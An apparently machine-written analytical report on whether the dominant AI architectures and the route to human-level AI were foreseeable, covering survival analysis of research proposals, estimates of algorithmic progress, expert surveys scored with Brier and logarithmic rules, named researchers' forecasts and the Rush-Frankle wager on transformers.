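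Early results suggested that new mechanisms would work better alongside attention than instead of it. Narang and colleagues tested the Synthesizer, a 2020 design that produces attention patterns without comparing tokens. Versions that replaced ordinary attention had losses of 1.96 to 2.01, far worse than the 1.84 of ordinary attention alone. Versions that combined the two did about as well as ordinary attention, with losses of 1.83 to 1.84.

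Judging by loss alone can also make a replacement look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, which keeps the comparisons but drops the step that makes the weights add up to 1. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard model's, but its average benchmark accuracy was 32%, compared with 48% for the standard model.

In 2026, the main challengers are designs that mix attention with linear or state-space layers, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Of the seven leading developers, only Alibaba is known to use such a mixture in a main model, but most of the others disclose too little to tell. No leading developer is known to have removed attention entirely, and the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a public bet on whether that will happen. Linear attention was first published more than six years ago and has not clearly become dominant, even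 as part of a mixture.

### Counting the proposals that are still waiting

Linear attention is therefore a censored case. Counting it as a failure would be premature, and leaving it out would discard the fact that it didn't become dominant in its first six years. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient for as long as researchers observed them.

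Suppose researchers have published ten proposals for improving a model. One became dominant after four years and another after six, an average of five years. The other eight have not become dominant and have been in print for 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 7, 8 and 9 years. The standard method is the Kaplan-Meier estimator. For each year in which a proposal became dominant, it takes all the proposals that had been in print that long without already becoming dominant, and calculates the share that did not become dominant that year. It then multiplies these shares together.

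| Years since publication | Proposals still in the running | Became dominant | Estimated share not yet dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 86% × 3/4 = 64% |

The estimated chance that a new proposal wins is therefore 14% within five years and 36% within six. Simply counting winners would give 10% for five years, because one of the ten won in that time, but this is too low because three of the others are less than four years old and may still win.

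The average of five years covers only the proposals that won. If researchers had published 90 more proposals and none had succeeded after nine years, the average would still be five years, but the estimated chance of winning within five years would fall from 14% to about 1%, or 1 in 97. Researchers need to know that chance because they have to choose what to study before they know which proposals will win. Similarly, the median of 2.3 years from Barnett's catalogue doesn't show how likely a new paper is to matter within 2.3 years.

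Survival analysis has to keep abandoned proposals in the count for as long as they fail to win, or its estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose the three oldest losers in the example had been abandoned after three years and removed from the count at that point. Only four proposals would remain in the count at year four, and one at year six, and the analysis would estimate that every proposal wins within six years.

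Proposals that were passed over occasionally come back. Convolutional networks did so after two decades. The Universal Transformer, proposed in 2018, may be another case. Narang's team could not get it to match the standard design in 2021, but The Information has reported that GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, uses a looped transformer, which is similar.

The method also assumes that new proposals will fare like old ones, which may not hold if companies now test ideas much faster. A reliable estimate would need a list of proposals drawn up before the results were known, with a date and an outcome for each. Narang's set comes closest, but it includes only changes that had already attracted some notice.

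### How much the components matter

The median also weights all 36 components equally. A group at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to pre-train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The typical component is the right thing to study if that reduction came from many small improvements, but if it came from one or two large ones, their dates matter far more.

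In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the gain came from by removing improvements from a small modern transformer, one at a time and together, and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, as multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to transformers, predicted a total of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times.

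The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But replacing four of the transformer's components, including SwiGLU and RMSNorm, with older versions put it at a disadvantage that hardly changed with scale.

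Gundlach's team then extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. They estimated that the switch from LSTMs to transformers had become worth a factor of 352, and that the switch from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more text was worth 3.7. All the gains they could account for multiplied to 3,360. Those two changes made up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply. A factor of about 6.5 remained unexplained. The extrapolation is long, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest Llama 3 has about 14,000 times as many.

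Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a stronger conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the rest to better data and to adapting software to new chips. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, compared with some $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimising the software and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, and other combinations would fit as well.

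Critics replied that Gundlach's team had tested only about six innovations, while models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised an earlier estimate from 3–5x to 10x. Gundlach answered that the paper covered 2012 to early 2023, and that later developments such as multi-head latent attention, the Muon optimizer and reinforcement learning were important but outside its scope.

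Gundlach's team directly tested only about five of the 36 components in Barnett's catalogue: the transformer, SwiGLU, RMSNorm, rotary position embeddings (which encode word order by rotating queries and keys) and an AdamW-type optimizer. They used calculations or published estimates for a few others, including Chinchilla scaling and mixture of experts. Another 13 components, by Barnett's classification, are faster ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations. Counting operations barely captures their benefit, but without some of them nobody could have trained Llama 3 on thousands of chips at once.

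The experiments are good evidence that several well-known refinements each brought only small gains, and weaker evidence about the untested ones. If the large gains did come from a few changes, the most important ages in the catalogue are those of the transformer (7.1 years) and Chinchilla scaling (2.3 years). The results also suggest why such changes are hard to spot early. A small experiment would have shown the transformer to be several times more efficient than an LSTM, but not hundreds of times. Retests like those of Narang and Zhao also use models far smaller than frontier models, so they could underrate or miss the next change of this kind.

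## What surveyed experts said would lead to human-level AI

Between 2009 and 2025, researchers surveyed AI specialists several times about which approach would lead to human-level AI, and in most of the surveys they also asked for a date. The answers show what whole groups expected, so hindsight distorts them less than it distorts a single remembered forecast. The question was also fairly easy, because respondents had to choose between broad families, such as neural networks and hand-written logic, and didn't have to foresee the transformer.

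### Two conference polls before AlexNet

In March 2009, three researchers surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Seventeen of them were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists eight choices for what the first AGIs would be based on. Seven were specific: neural networks, evolutionary learning, probability theory, logic that allows for uncertainty, nonlinear dynamical systems, mathematical theory and a large store of knowledge entered by hand. The eighth was an "integrative design" that combined several of these.

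Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that no specific approach had strong support from more than a few respondents, though probability theory had the most supporters. The full paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), adds that a majority favoured the integrative approach. Several respondents advised funders to spread modest sums over many groups, because well-funded efforts with a single guiding idea, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, had failed.

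Integrating several approaches is sensible advice for someone who can't tell which one will win, but it is hard to grade as a forecast. Many AI products now combine a language model with a search engine and a program that runs code. Supporters of integration could call this a success, and critics could reply that most of the products' abilities come from one neural network.

In January 2011, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled people at its conference on machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports 32 answers to a question about how closely the first human-level AI would resemble a human brain. Eight people expected something extremely close to biology, such as a copy of a brain in software. Twelve expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial one. If the whole population were evenly divided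 among the three answers, a sample of 32 would be at least this uneven about 60% of the time, so the poll gives no sign that the group favored any one of them.

Sandberg and Bostrom contrast this flat result with the strong preference for integration at AGI-09, and note that the earlier survey listed more specific methods. That list may have produced some of the preference, because a single broad option can easily come first when specialists are split among seven narrow ones.

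### The Müller-Bostrom survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a larger survey, run from November 2012 to May 2013, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They contacted 549 people from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They received 170 responses. The survey asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options.

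| Option | Ticked by | Option | Ticked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Another method known to at least one investigator | 23.7% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
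| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | Robotics | 4.1% |
| A method currently completely unknown | 32.5% | Bayesian nets | 2.6% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | | |

The first invitations went out shortly after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and the last group answered about half a year later. Most ImageNet teams were using convolutional networks by the end of 2013, yet 60% of the survey's respondents did not select neural networks. If the ImageNet result had changed many minds, the groups that answered in spring might have favoured neural networks more than those that answered in autumn. Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups on this option. But only 29 of the most cited authors replied, and the margin of error for that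 group is about 18 percentage points, so a large shift could have gone undetected.

The groups did differ on whole brain emulation. None of the most cited authors ticked it, compared with 46% of the AGI conference-goers, who made up about two thirds of those who ticked it. The overall percentages therefore depend on who replied, and 72 of the 170 responses came from the AGI group.

Wording probably mattered too. Probability theory had led the specific approaches at AGI-09, but four years later Bayesian nets, which are diagrams of how some probabilities depend on others, came last with four or five ticks. This is probably because "probability theory" covers a whole branch of mathematics while a Bayesian net is one particular tool, though opinion may also have shifted.

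Some respondents also seem to have ticked the boxes loosely. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but on the next question only two said the chance of such AI would never reach 10%, and only seven said it would never reach 50%. Many of the 30 may have taken the option to mean that no single method would be enough. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the options were "not of much significance". They had included the question partly to make people think about what human-level AI would involve before giving a date.

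They found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. The dates also varied less from survey to survey than the approaches did. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 at AGI-09 (for passing a Turing test), 2050 in the 2011 poll and 2040 in this survey. Agreement between surveys doesn't prove that the dates are accurate, but the pattern fits an argument from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. On a page last updated in 2016, it argued that capabilities are probably easier to forecast over the long term than the technical solutions that deliver them, because economic incentives favor a capability more strongly than any one way of providing it.

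### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and anyone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

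The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is easiest to read as a gain over some baseline:

log₂(p / b)

Here b is the baseline's probability for the same outcome, and the result is in bits. A gain of one bit means the forecaster's probability for the outcome was twice the baseline's, and a loss of one bit means it was half.

Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. If someone thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, their expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, it worsens to 0.30. The rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. When an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.1% has 0.998, which is hardly worse. Under the logarithmic rule, the first loses 5.6 bits relative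 to a 50% forecast, the second loses 9.0, and someone who said 0% would lose infinitely many.

Both rules can be tested on real answers to one question in the 2011 poll. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for the probability that IBM's Watson would beat the human champions at *Jeopardy!* the following month, which it did.

| Forecast | Probability of a Watson win | Brier score | Gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
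| Lowest answer | 30% | 0.49 | −0.74 bits |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Median answer | 64.5% | 0.13 | +0.37 bits |
| Highest answer | 90% | 0.01 | +0.85 bits |

Unlike the Watson question, the questions about approaches to human-level AI had no date, no clear winner and no numerical answers.

### A stand-in for the outcome

AGI has no agreed definition, and nobody has the authority to declare that it has arrived, so we can't score the experts' answers about what would lead to it. We can, however, check what developers use to build frontier systems. In 2026 they use neural networks, mostly transformers or close relatives, and train them on very large datasets with specialised chips.

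This stand-in favours whatever is in fashion at the time of scoring. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), pointed out that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A scorer might have marked that answer correct in 2016 but would probably mark it wrong in 2026. The broader answer "neural networks" would have been correct in both years, because AlphaGo used them too. Broad answers are safer to score this way, but they are less useful to a safety researcher deciding what to study.

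The stand-in could also be unfair to respondents who were thinking further ahead. Someone who ticked "integrated cognitive architectures" in 2012 was making a claim about AI that can do most human jobs. If such AI turns out to need an integrated cognitive architecture, that person was right, even if frontier models in 2026 didn't use one.

### Half a bit better than an even spread

The percentages in the Müller-Bostrom survey add up to 473.5%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five options. Neural networks received 39.6 of those 473.5 points, or 8.4% of all ticks. If respondents had spread their ticks evenly over the 17 options, each would have received 5.9%. With neural networks as the correct answer, the gain is

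log₂(8.4 / 5.9) ≈ 0.51 bits

The surveyed experts as a group gave neural networks, the right answer, about 1.4 times as much weight as an even spread across the options would have. They gained about an eighth of the 4.1 bits that a forecaster certain of neural networks would have gained over an even spread.

The Brier score gives a similar result. With more than two options, it is the sum of (p − o)² over all of them, where p is the probability given to an option and o is 1 if that option turned out to be correct and 0 if not. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The shares of ticks score 0.904, and an even spread scores 0.941.

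The result also depends on which options count as correct. There is a good case for counting faster hardware and large datasets, since AlexNet and GPT-3 both relied on them. There is also a good case for counting "a method currently completely unknown", because nobody had yet published the transformer in 2012.

| What counts as correct | Share of ticks | Share under an even spread | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
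| Neural networks | 8.4% | 5.9% | +0.51 bits |
| Neural networks, hardware or datasets | 23.7% | 17.6% | +0.43 bits |
| Neural networks or an unknown method | 15.2% | 11.8% | +0.37 bits |
| An unknown method only | 6.9% | 5.9% | +0.22 bits |

Counting hardware and datasets as correct along with neural networks nearly triples the correct share but slightly lowers the gain over an even spread. An even spread would also have given three options three times the share of one, and respondents ticked hardware and datasets a little less often than neural networks. If Bayesian nets had come to dominate the field instead, the group would have lost 3.4 bits.

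All these figures wrongly treat shares of ticks as probabilities. Each person's probabilities for rival outcomes have to add up to 100%, but ticking one option doesn't stop a respondent from ticking others. Counting ticks therefore gives the most weight to the least decided people, because they tick the most options. If one respondent ticks only neural networks and another ticks nine other options, neural networks get 10% of the ticks. If each person had instead divided 100% evenly among their own choices, the average for neural networks would be 50%.

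More than one option could also be right. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets succeeded together, so someone who ticked all three described the present better than someone who ticked only one. The 5.9% baseline also depends on how the survey's designers divided the list. It gives swarm intelligence the same weight as neural networks, and it would change if they had merged two options or split one.

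The 39.6% can also be read as the group's probability that neural networks would be among the main contributors. Since they were, the Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss, and the logarithmic score is 0.34 bits worse. This reading is flawed too, because people who left a box empty may still have thought the approach had a fair chance. The survey can therefore look half a bit better than chance or a third of a bit worse, depending on how chance is defined.

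Even without probabilities, the ranking suggests that the surveyed experts knew something. Neural networks, hardware and datasets came fourth, fifth and sixth of the 17 options. In a random order, all three would land in the top six only about 3% of the time. We chose those three knowing how things turned out, so the result is less impressive than that figure implies. The ranking would not have been enough to guide a research programme, since three other approaches ranked higher and the survey gave no strong reason to prefer neural networks.

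### Interviews with safety researchers

McLean, who worked at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them what the first human-level AI would most likely look like. "Human-level" meant able to do roughly all economically valuable thinking tasks more cheaply than a person. By the time of the interviews, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made language models the obvious candidate.

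Seven people expected human-level AI to come from systems not radically different from the transformer-based models of the time, with changes to the architecture and training, better reinforcement learning, and software to help the model make and carry out plans. Four expected it to come from something quite different. The others can't be assigned to either group, because McLean counted only views that people brought up and did not cover every topic in every interview.

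The doubters gave reasons that others could check later:

- Adam Gleave thought developers might run out of training data before they reached human level, and would then need a system that learns more efficiently. Gleave also wondered whether skill at short tasks, such as a textbook problem, would carry over to long ones, such as writing the textbook.
- Ryan Greenblatt thought models might have to reason in something other than words, which would probably require a deeper recurrent architecture. If The Information is right that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, OpenAI has taken a step in that direction.
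- David Krueger expected many components that nobody had yet invented, perhaps with several neural networks passing information to one another.

Four people discussed whether human-level AI would be a neural network of any kind, and three thought it would. Krueger put the chance that it would be built primarily from deep learning at 60–80%, a numerical forecast that could eventually be scored. At the midpoint of 70%, Krueger would score 0.49 bits better than a coin toss if human-level AI is built primarily from deep learning, and 0.74 bits worse if it isn't.

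Two of the seven who expected a scaled-up language model had a further reason to focus on that possibility, even if it wasn't the most likely one. Researchers can look for signs of how things might go wrong in current models, but not in systems from a paradigm that doesn't exist yet. Answers about what is likely may therefore partly reflect what is useful to work on. The sample also leaned towards people who regard AI as a threat to humanity's future, and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose members have often held different views.

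### The AAAI survey of 2025

University researchers were more sceptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group. The survey found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (systems with a physical body), so the 76% may come from a self-selected part of the 475.

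Many respondents also expected a large role for symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. When asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need, 61.8% said at least half. Nobody has defined how to measure such a percentage. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had beaten the average human competitor in a mathematics competition, was entirely a neural network, but a program with fixed rules had graded its answers during training. It could therefore count as 0% symbolic or as partly symbolic. If only the model counts, its results are evidence against the majority's view, at least for mathematics.

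Press accounts turned the 76% figure into different claims. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows "current AI approaches" to language models. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes the question as whether neural networks alone would be enough. One of these claims could prove true and the other false, depending on what the first AGI is.

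| If the first AGI is ... | Did scaling up current approaches work? | Was it a language model? | Were neural networks enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger reasoning model of the 2025 type | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new kind of neural network that learns mainly from video and robots | No | No | Yes |
| A language model joined to a new logic engine | No | In part | No |

In the second case, the AAAI majority and the interviewees who expected a neural network would both be right. The 76% result is also compatible with much of what McLean's seven said, because they expected changes to the architecture and training as well as greater size.

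Whether the AAAI majority was right depends on what "current" meant in March 2025. It should include reasoning training, which most leading developers had adopted by about then. If a scaled-up model of that kind reached AGI, that would count against the majority, while an AGI that depended on a technique published later would count in its favour. But any frontier model will contain some new techniques, so a sceptic could always point to one and say that scaling alone had not been enough. Ten of the 36 components in Barnett's catalogue were less than a year old when Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 used them.

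A fairer test would remove the newer techniques and estimate how much more computation the system would then need to reach the same abilities, as Gundlach's team did for older improvements. The majority was wrong if ten times as much would have been enough, since scaling would then have worked, and right if no affordable amount would have been. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and people would have to agree on it before they knew the result.

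The survey set no deadline, so the majority can't be proven wrong until somebody builds AGI. The early evidence is against their view. Leading developers in late 2026 still rely on pre-training followed by reasoning training, and Epoch AI's index of record scores rose faster after April 2024 than before. Scoring the forecast would also require turning "unlikely" into a probability. If it meant 20%, the majority would get a Brier score of 0.64 if current methods led to AGI and 0.04 if they didn't. Even the first outcome wouldn't prove that 20% had been unreasonable, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

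## Forecasts by named people, a wager and prediction markets

People who argue about whether modern AI was foreseeable tend to cite individuals more than surveys. Two of those individuals, Shane Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have more mixed records than their reputations suggest. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, is the usual example of someone who foresaw modern AI. Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a common example of someone who backed the wrong approach.

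### Rules for a fair record

Many well-known forecasts are misquotations. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced several to their original sources. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, but he also listed jobs that people would still do relatively better. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and Minsky denied having said it.

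Four rules help to keep a record fair:

- The statement has a date and is specific enough to turn out wrong.
- Nobody chose the forecasters because they turned out right.
- The record includes the same person's wrong calls.
- Being right about the approach and being right about the date get separate grades.

The site AGIRecord shows why the last rule is needed. Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, but AGIRecord's page *Shane Legg* lists 2018 as the predicted arrival and marks the forecast incorrect. A 10% chance means Legg thought arrival by 2018 was unlikely, and that part of his forecast has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01.

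The five people below don't fully satisfy the second rule, because people still argue about their forecasts. Their records can show what a good forecast looked like, but not how often such forecasts come true.

### Shane Legg

Legg explained his reasoning in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported the forecast that December, which confirms its date. Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, and concluded that computing power would no longer be the obstacle. He saw finding the right algorithms as the remaining problem and looked to the brain for hints.

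He argued that neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning. The cortex was much harder to understand, but he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years. His first candidate was the deep belief network, a stack of layers that learns to model its input without labels. He put the most likely year for human-level AI at 2025, the mean at 2028 and the 90% range at 2018 to 2036.

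The predicted approach was broadly right, since by 2023 most leading developers trained a large neural network to model data and then improved it with reinforcement learning. The details were mostly wrong, since deep belief networks fell out of use and transformers owe little to neuroscience. The computing forecast was about two years early, because no supercomputer passed 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test until 2022.

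Readers challenged the narrow range in the comments at the time. Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident when other experts disagreed, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave similar estimates, but admitted that they were quite likely a biased selection.

Legg's dates are hard to grade because his forecasts may be inconsistent. In a 2011 interview, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. If his 2009 range left 5% on each side, it implied a 95% chance by 2036, so the later forecast was much less confident about the 2030s and 2040s. Yet at the end of 2011 he said that his prediction hadn't changed. His midpoint has been steadier, and he still gives even odds for 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane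 Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do.

Legg also got some predictions wrong. In *The Teenies* (Legg, 2010), he predicted that the graphics card market would collapse during the decade because the cards would become more powerful than consumers needed. Weeks earlier, he had noted that these cards could train deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. He softened the prediction on 15 January after readers objected. He also expected machine learning to stay mostly out of public view, and face recognition to remain limited to uses where errors matter little.

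He was right that AGI projects would become better funded and more mainstream, particularly from 2015, though his own company helped make that happen. At the end of 2011 he predicted that within eight years a single system would have basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language. The closest match, DeepMind's Gato, came in 2022 and did not process sound.

Legg was also right about safety. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk in which he expected many groups to be working on brain-like AGI by the early 2020s, with no practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes. Many groups were working on AGI by then, though most weren't copying the brain, and no such theory exists.

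### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky made two criticisms of neural networks in 2008. In a November blog post, *Failure By Analogy*, he attacked the argument that they should work because they resemble the human brain. He pointed out that they also resemble an earthworm's brain, so the resemblance is weak evidence of what they can do. In a book chapter from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he objected that users can't tell how neural networks reach decisions, and that the people who developed them had not been thinking about long-term safety.

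Some people who shared these doubts say that the second criticism was the important one and that Yudkowsky was wrong only about timing. They say he never denied that neural networks could work but, like almost everyone, thought they were very far from mattering. In 2008, the networks' showpiece was winning contests at reading handwritten digits. Yudkowsky conceded part of the point in a March 2023 podcast with Lex Fridman, where he said that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected the technology to become.

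The chapter supports this account, and the warning about opacity has held up. Researchers can now identify some of what happens inside a network, but they still can't reliably read its reasoning from its weights. However, the rest was a bigger mistake than "an error of timing" suggests. Someone who expects an approach not to matter until 2060 has little reason to study it in 2010, and Yudkowsky's institute spent most of the following decade on mathematical theories of ideal agents. The prediction "Neural networks will work eventually" also has no date, so it could never have been proved wrong.

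### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, argued in his November 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment* that people might build "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that requires no fundamentally new discovery about how intelligence works. He suggested that a large neural network might reproduce the quick, intuitive part of human thinking. Developers could add simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, then train the whole system with some form of reinforcement learning, possibly combined with other methods such as imitation learning.

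Christiano's statement has held up better than any other in the set. Pre-training on human text is a kind of imitation, and developers then use reinforcement learning. The transformer appeared seven months after the essay, but its main mechanism had already been published. Other suggestions, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task into nested subtasks, have not become standard. Christiano called prosaic AGI only plausible and gave no probability or date for it. He also helped develop RLHF, so he was partly predicting his own field's next steps.

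In late 2021, Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both forecasters had thought the result unlikely, but Yudkowsky scored at least one bit better than Christiano on the logarithmic scoring rule. Christiano had been more accurate about the approach but less accurate about the speed.

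### Two sceptics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised deep learning since its first successes. In November 2012, he wrote in *The New Yorker* that it was only part of what intelligent machines would need, because it had no obvious way to do logical inference or represent causes. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, he made ten criticisms and concluded that reaching AGI would require other techniques alongside deep learning.

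Marcus could say that this forecast hasn't failed, since there is no consensus that AGI has arrived. But the reasons he gave look weaker now. Neural networks trained on problems with checkable answers can do long chains of mathematical reasoning without a separate logic engine inside the model. His article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. He did correctly predict in December 2022 that GPT-4 would still make things up.

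Marcus says he has been proved right. He argued in July 2025 that models such as OpenAI's o3, which can write and run programs while solving a problem, are the hybrids of neural networks and symbols that he had called for. That is a fair description of many AI products but a less convincing defence of his original forecast, because the neural network writes the program and determines when to use it.

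Yann LeCun, who built the 1989 digit reader, doubts language models but not neural networks. At a conference in December 2016, he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict unlabelled data was most of the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. InstructGPT followed almost exactly this order five years later, with pre-training, then example answers, then reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's role has since grown, as the computation used to turn DeepSeek's base model into R1 shows.

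LeCun was less accurate about what language models would never learn. In a January 2022 podcast, he gave the example that pushing a table also moves the object on it. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text wouldn't learn it. By 2023, OpenAI's chat models could answer such questions. LeCun maintains that giving fluent answers is different from having a working model of the physical world. In June 2022, he proposed an alternative, a network that predicts abstract descriptions of what will happen next instead of every pixel or word. He left Meta in late 2025 to build a company around such ideas. It is not yet clear whether that approach will win.

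### Grades

"Notice" in the table is the time from each statement to the year when most leading developers used the approach. For Legg's and Christiano's statements and LeCun's cake analogy, that year is 2023, when RLHF became dominant.

| Statement | Approach, judged in December 2026 | Level of detail | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Wrong about how soon neural networks would matter, right that they would be opaque | Low | None |
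| Legg, 2009 | Right about learned models with reinforcement learning, wrong about copying the brain | Medium | About 13 years |
| Marcus, 2012 | Wrong so far about the model itself, partly right about the tools around it | Low | About 10 years, if tools count |
| Christiano, 2016 | Right so far | Medium | 6 to 7 years |
| LeCun's cake, 2016 | Right about the order of training, too low on reinforcement learning | Medium | 6 to 7 years |
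| LeCun on text, 2022 | Wrong about what text can teach, undecided about his alternative | High | None |

The correct forecasts were about broad families of methods, and their specific details were the least reliable part. A safety researcher who trusted Legg in 2009 would have correctly chosen to study neural networks and reinforcement learning, but might have spent several years on deep belief networks.

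### The wager between Rush and Frankle

Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle made a bet about a much narrower claim. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and otherwise Rush wins. Rush is a researcher at Cornell Tech who also worked at the AI company Hugging Face. Frankle was connected with Harvard at the time of the bet and later became chief AI scientist at the data company Databricks. The terms are on *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold.

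Rush explained his side in a podcast interview (Potts, 2022). He had been impressed by S4, a state-space model that did well on several tasks, and wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically different. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he concluded that almost nothing important had changed and that code from 2017 would still roughly work.

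He already expected to lose. Companies plan very large training runs years ahead, he said, so they avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists. Chip designers may then build hardware to suit transformers, which makes alternatives even harder to try. He described the wager as a bet on the sociology of science as much as on language processing.

Frankle's reasons come from TubeGraph's machine-written summary of a later podcast, so the wording may not be his. According to the summary, he thinks good architectures take about a generation to find. The LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers displaced, dates from 1997, twenty years before the transformer. He expects science to move in big leaps followed by long periods of consolidation, and finds the idea that something will suddenly overtake the transformer "ahistorical". He also says it is unclear whether transformers are better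 than LSTMs or have just received more effort. Scaling experiments by Gundlach's team suggest they are better, at least for large models.

### What forecasters thought of the wager

A price of 64% on Manifold means traders can buy, for 64 units of play money, a share that pays 100 if the answer is yes. Metaculus, another forecasting site, combines individual predictions instead. Its forecast for a question on the wager by Aldred and elifland was 72% in October 2024, 90% in 2025, and 98%, from 19 forecasters, that November.

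Manifold's traders were less sure about the same wager than Metaculus's forecasters. Their price was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The price was already low in August, but part of the April gap could reflect new information, since mixed designs had spread in the five months after the last Metaculus forecast.

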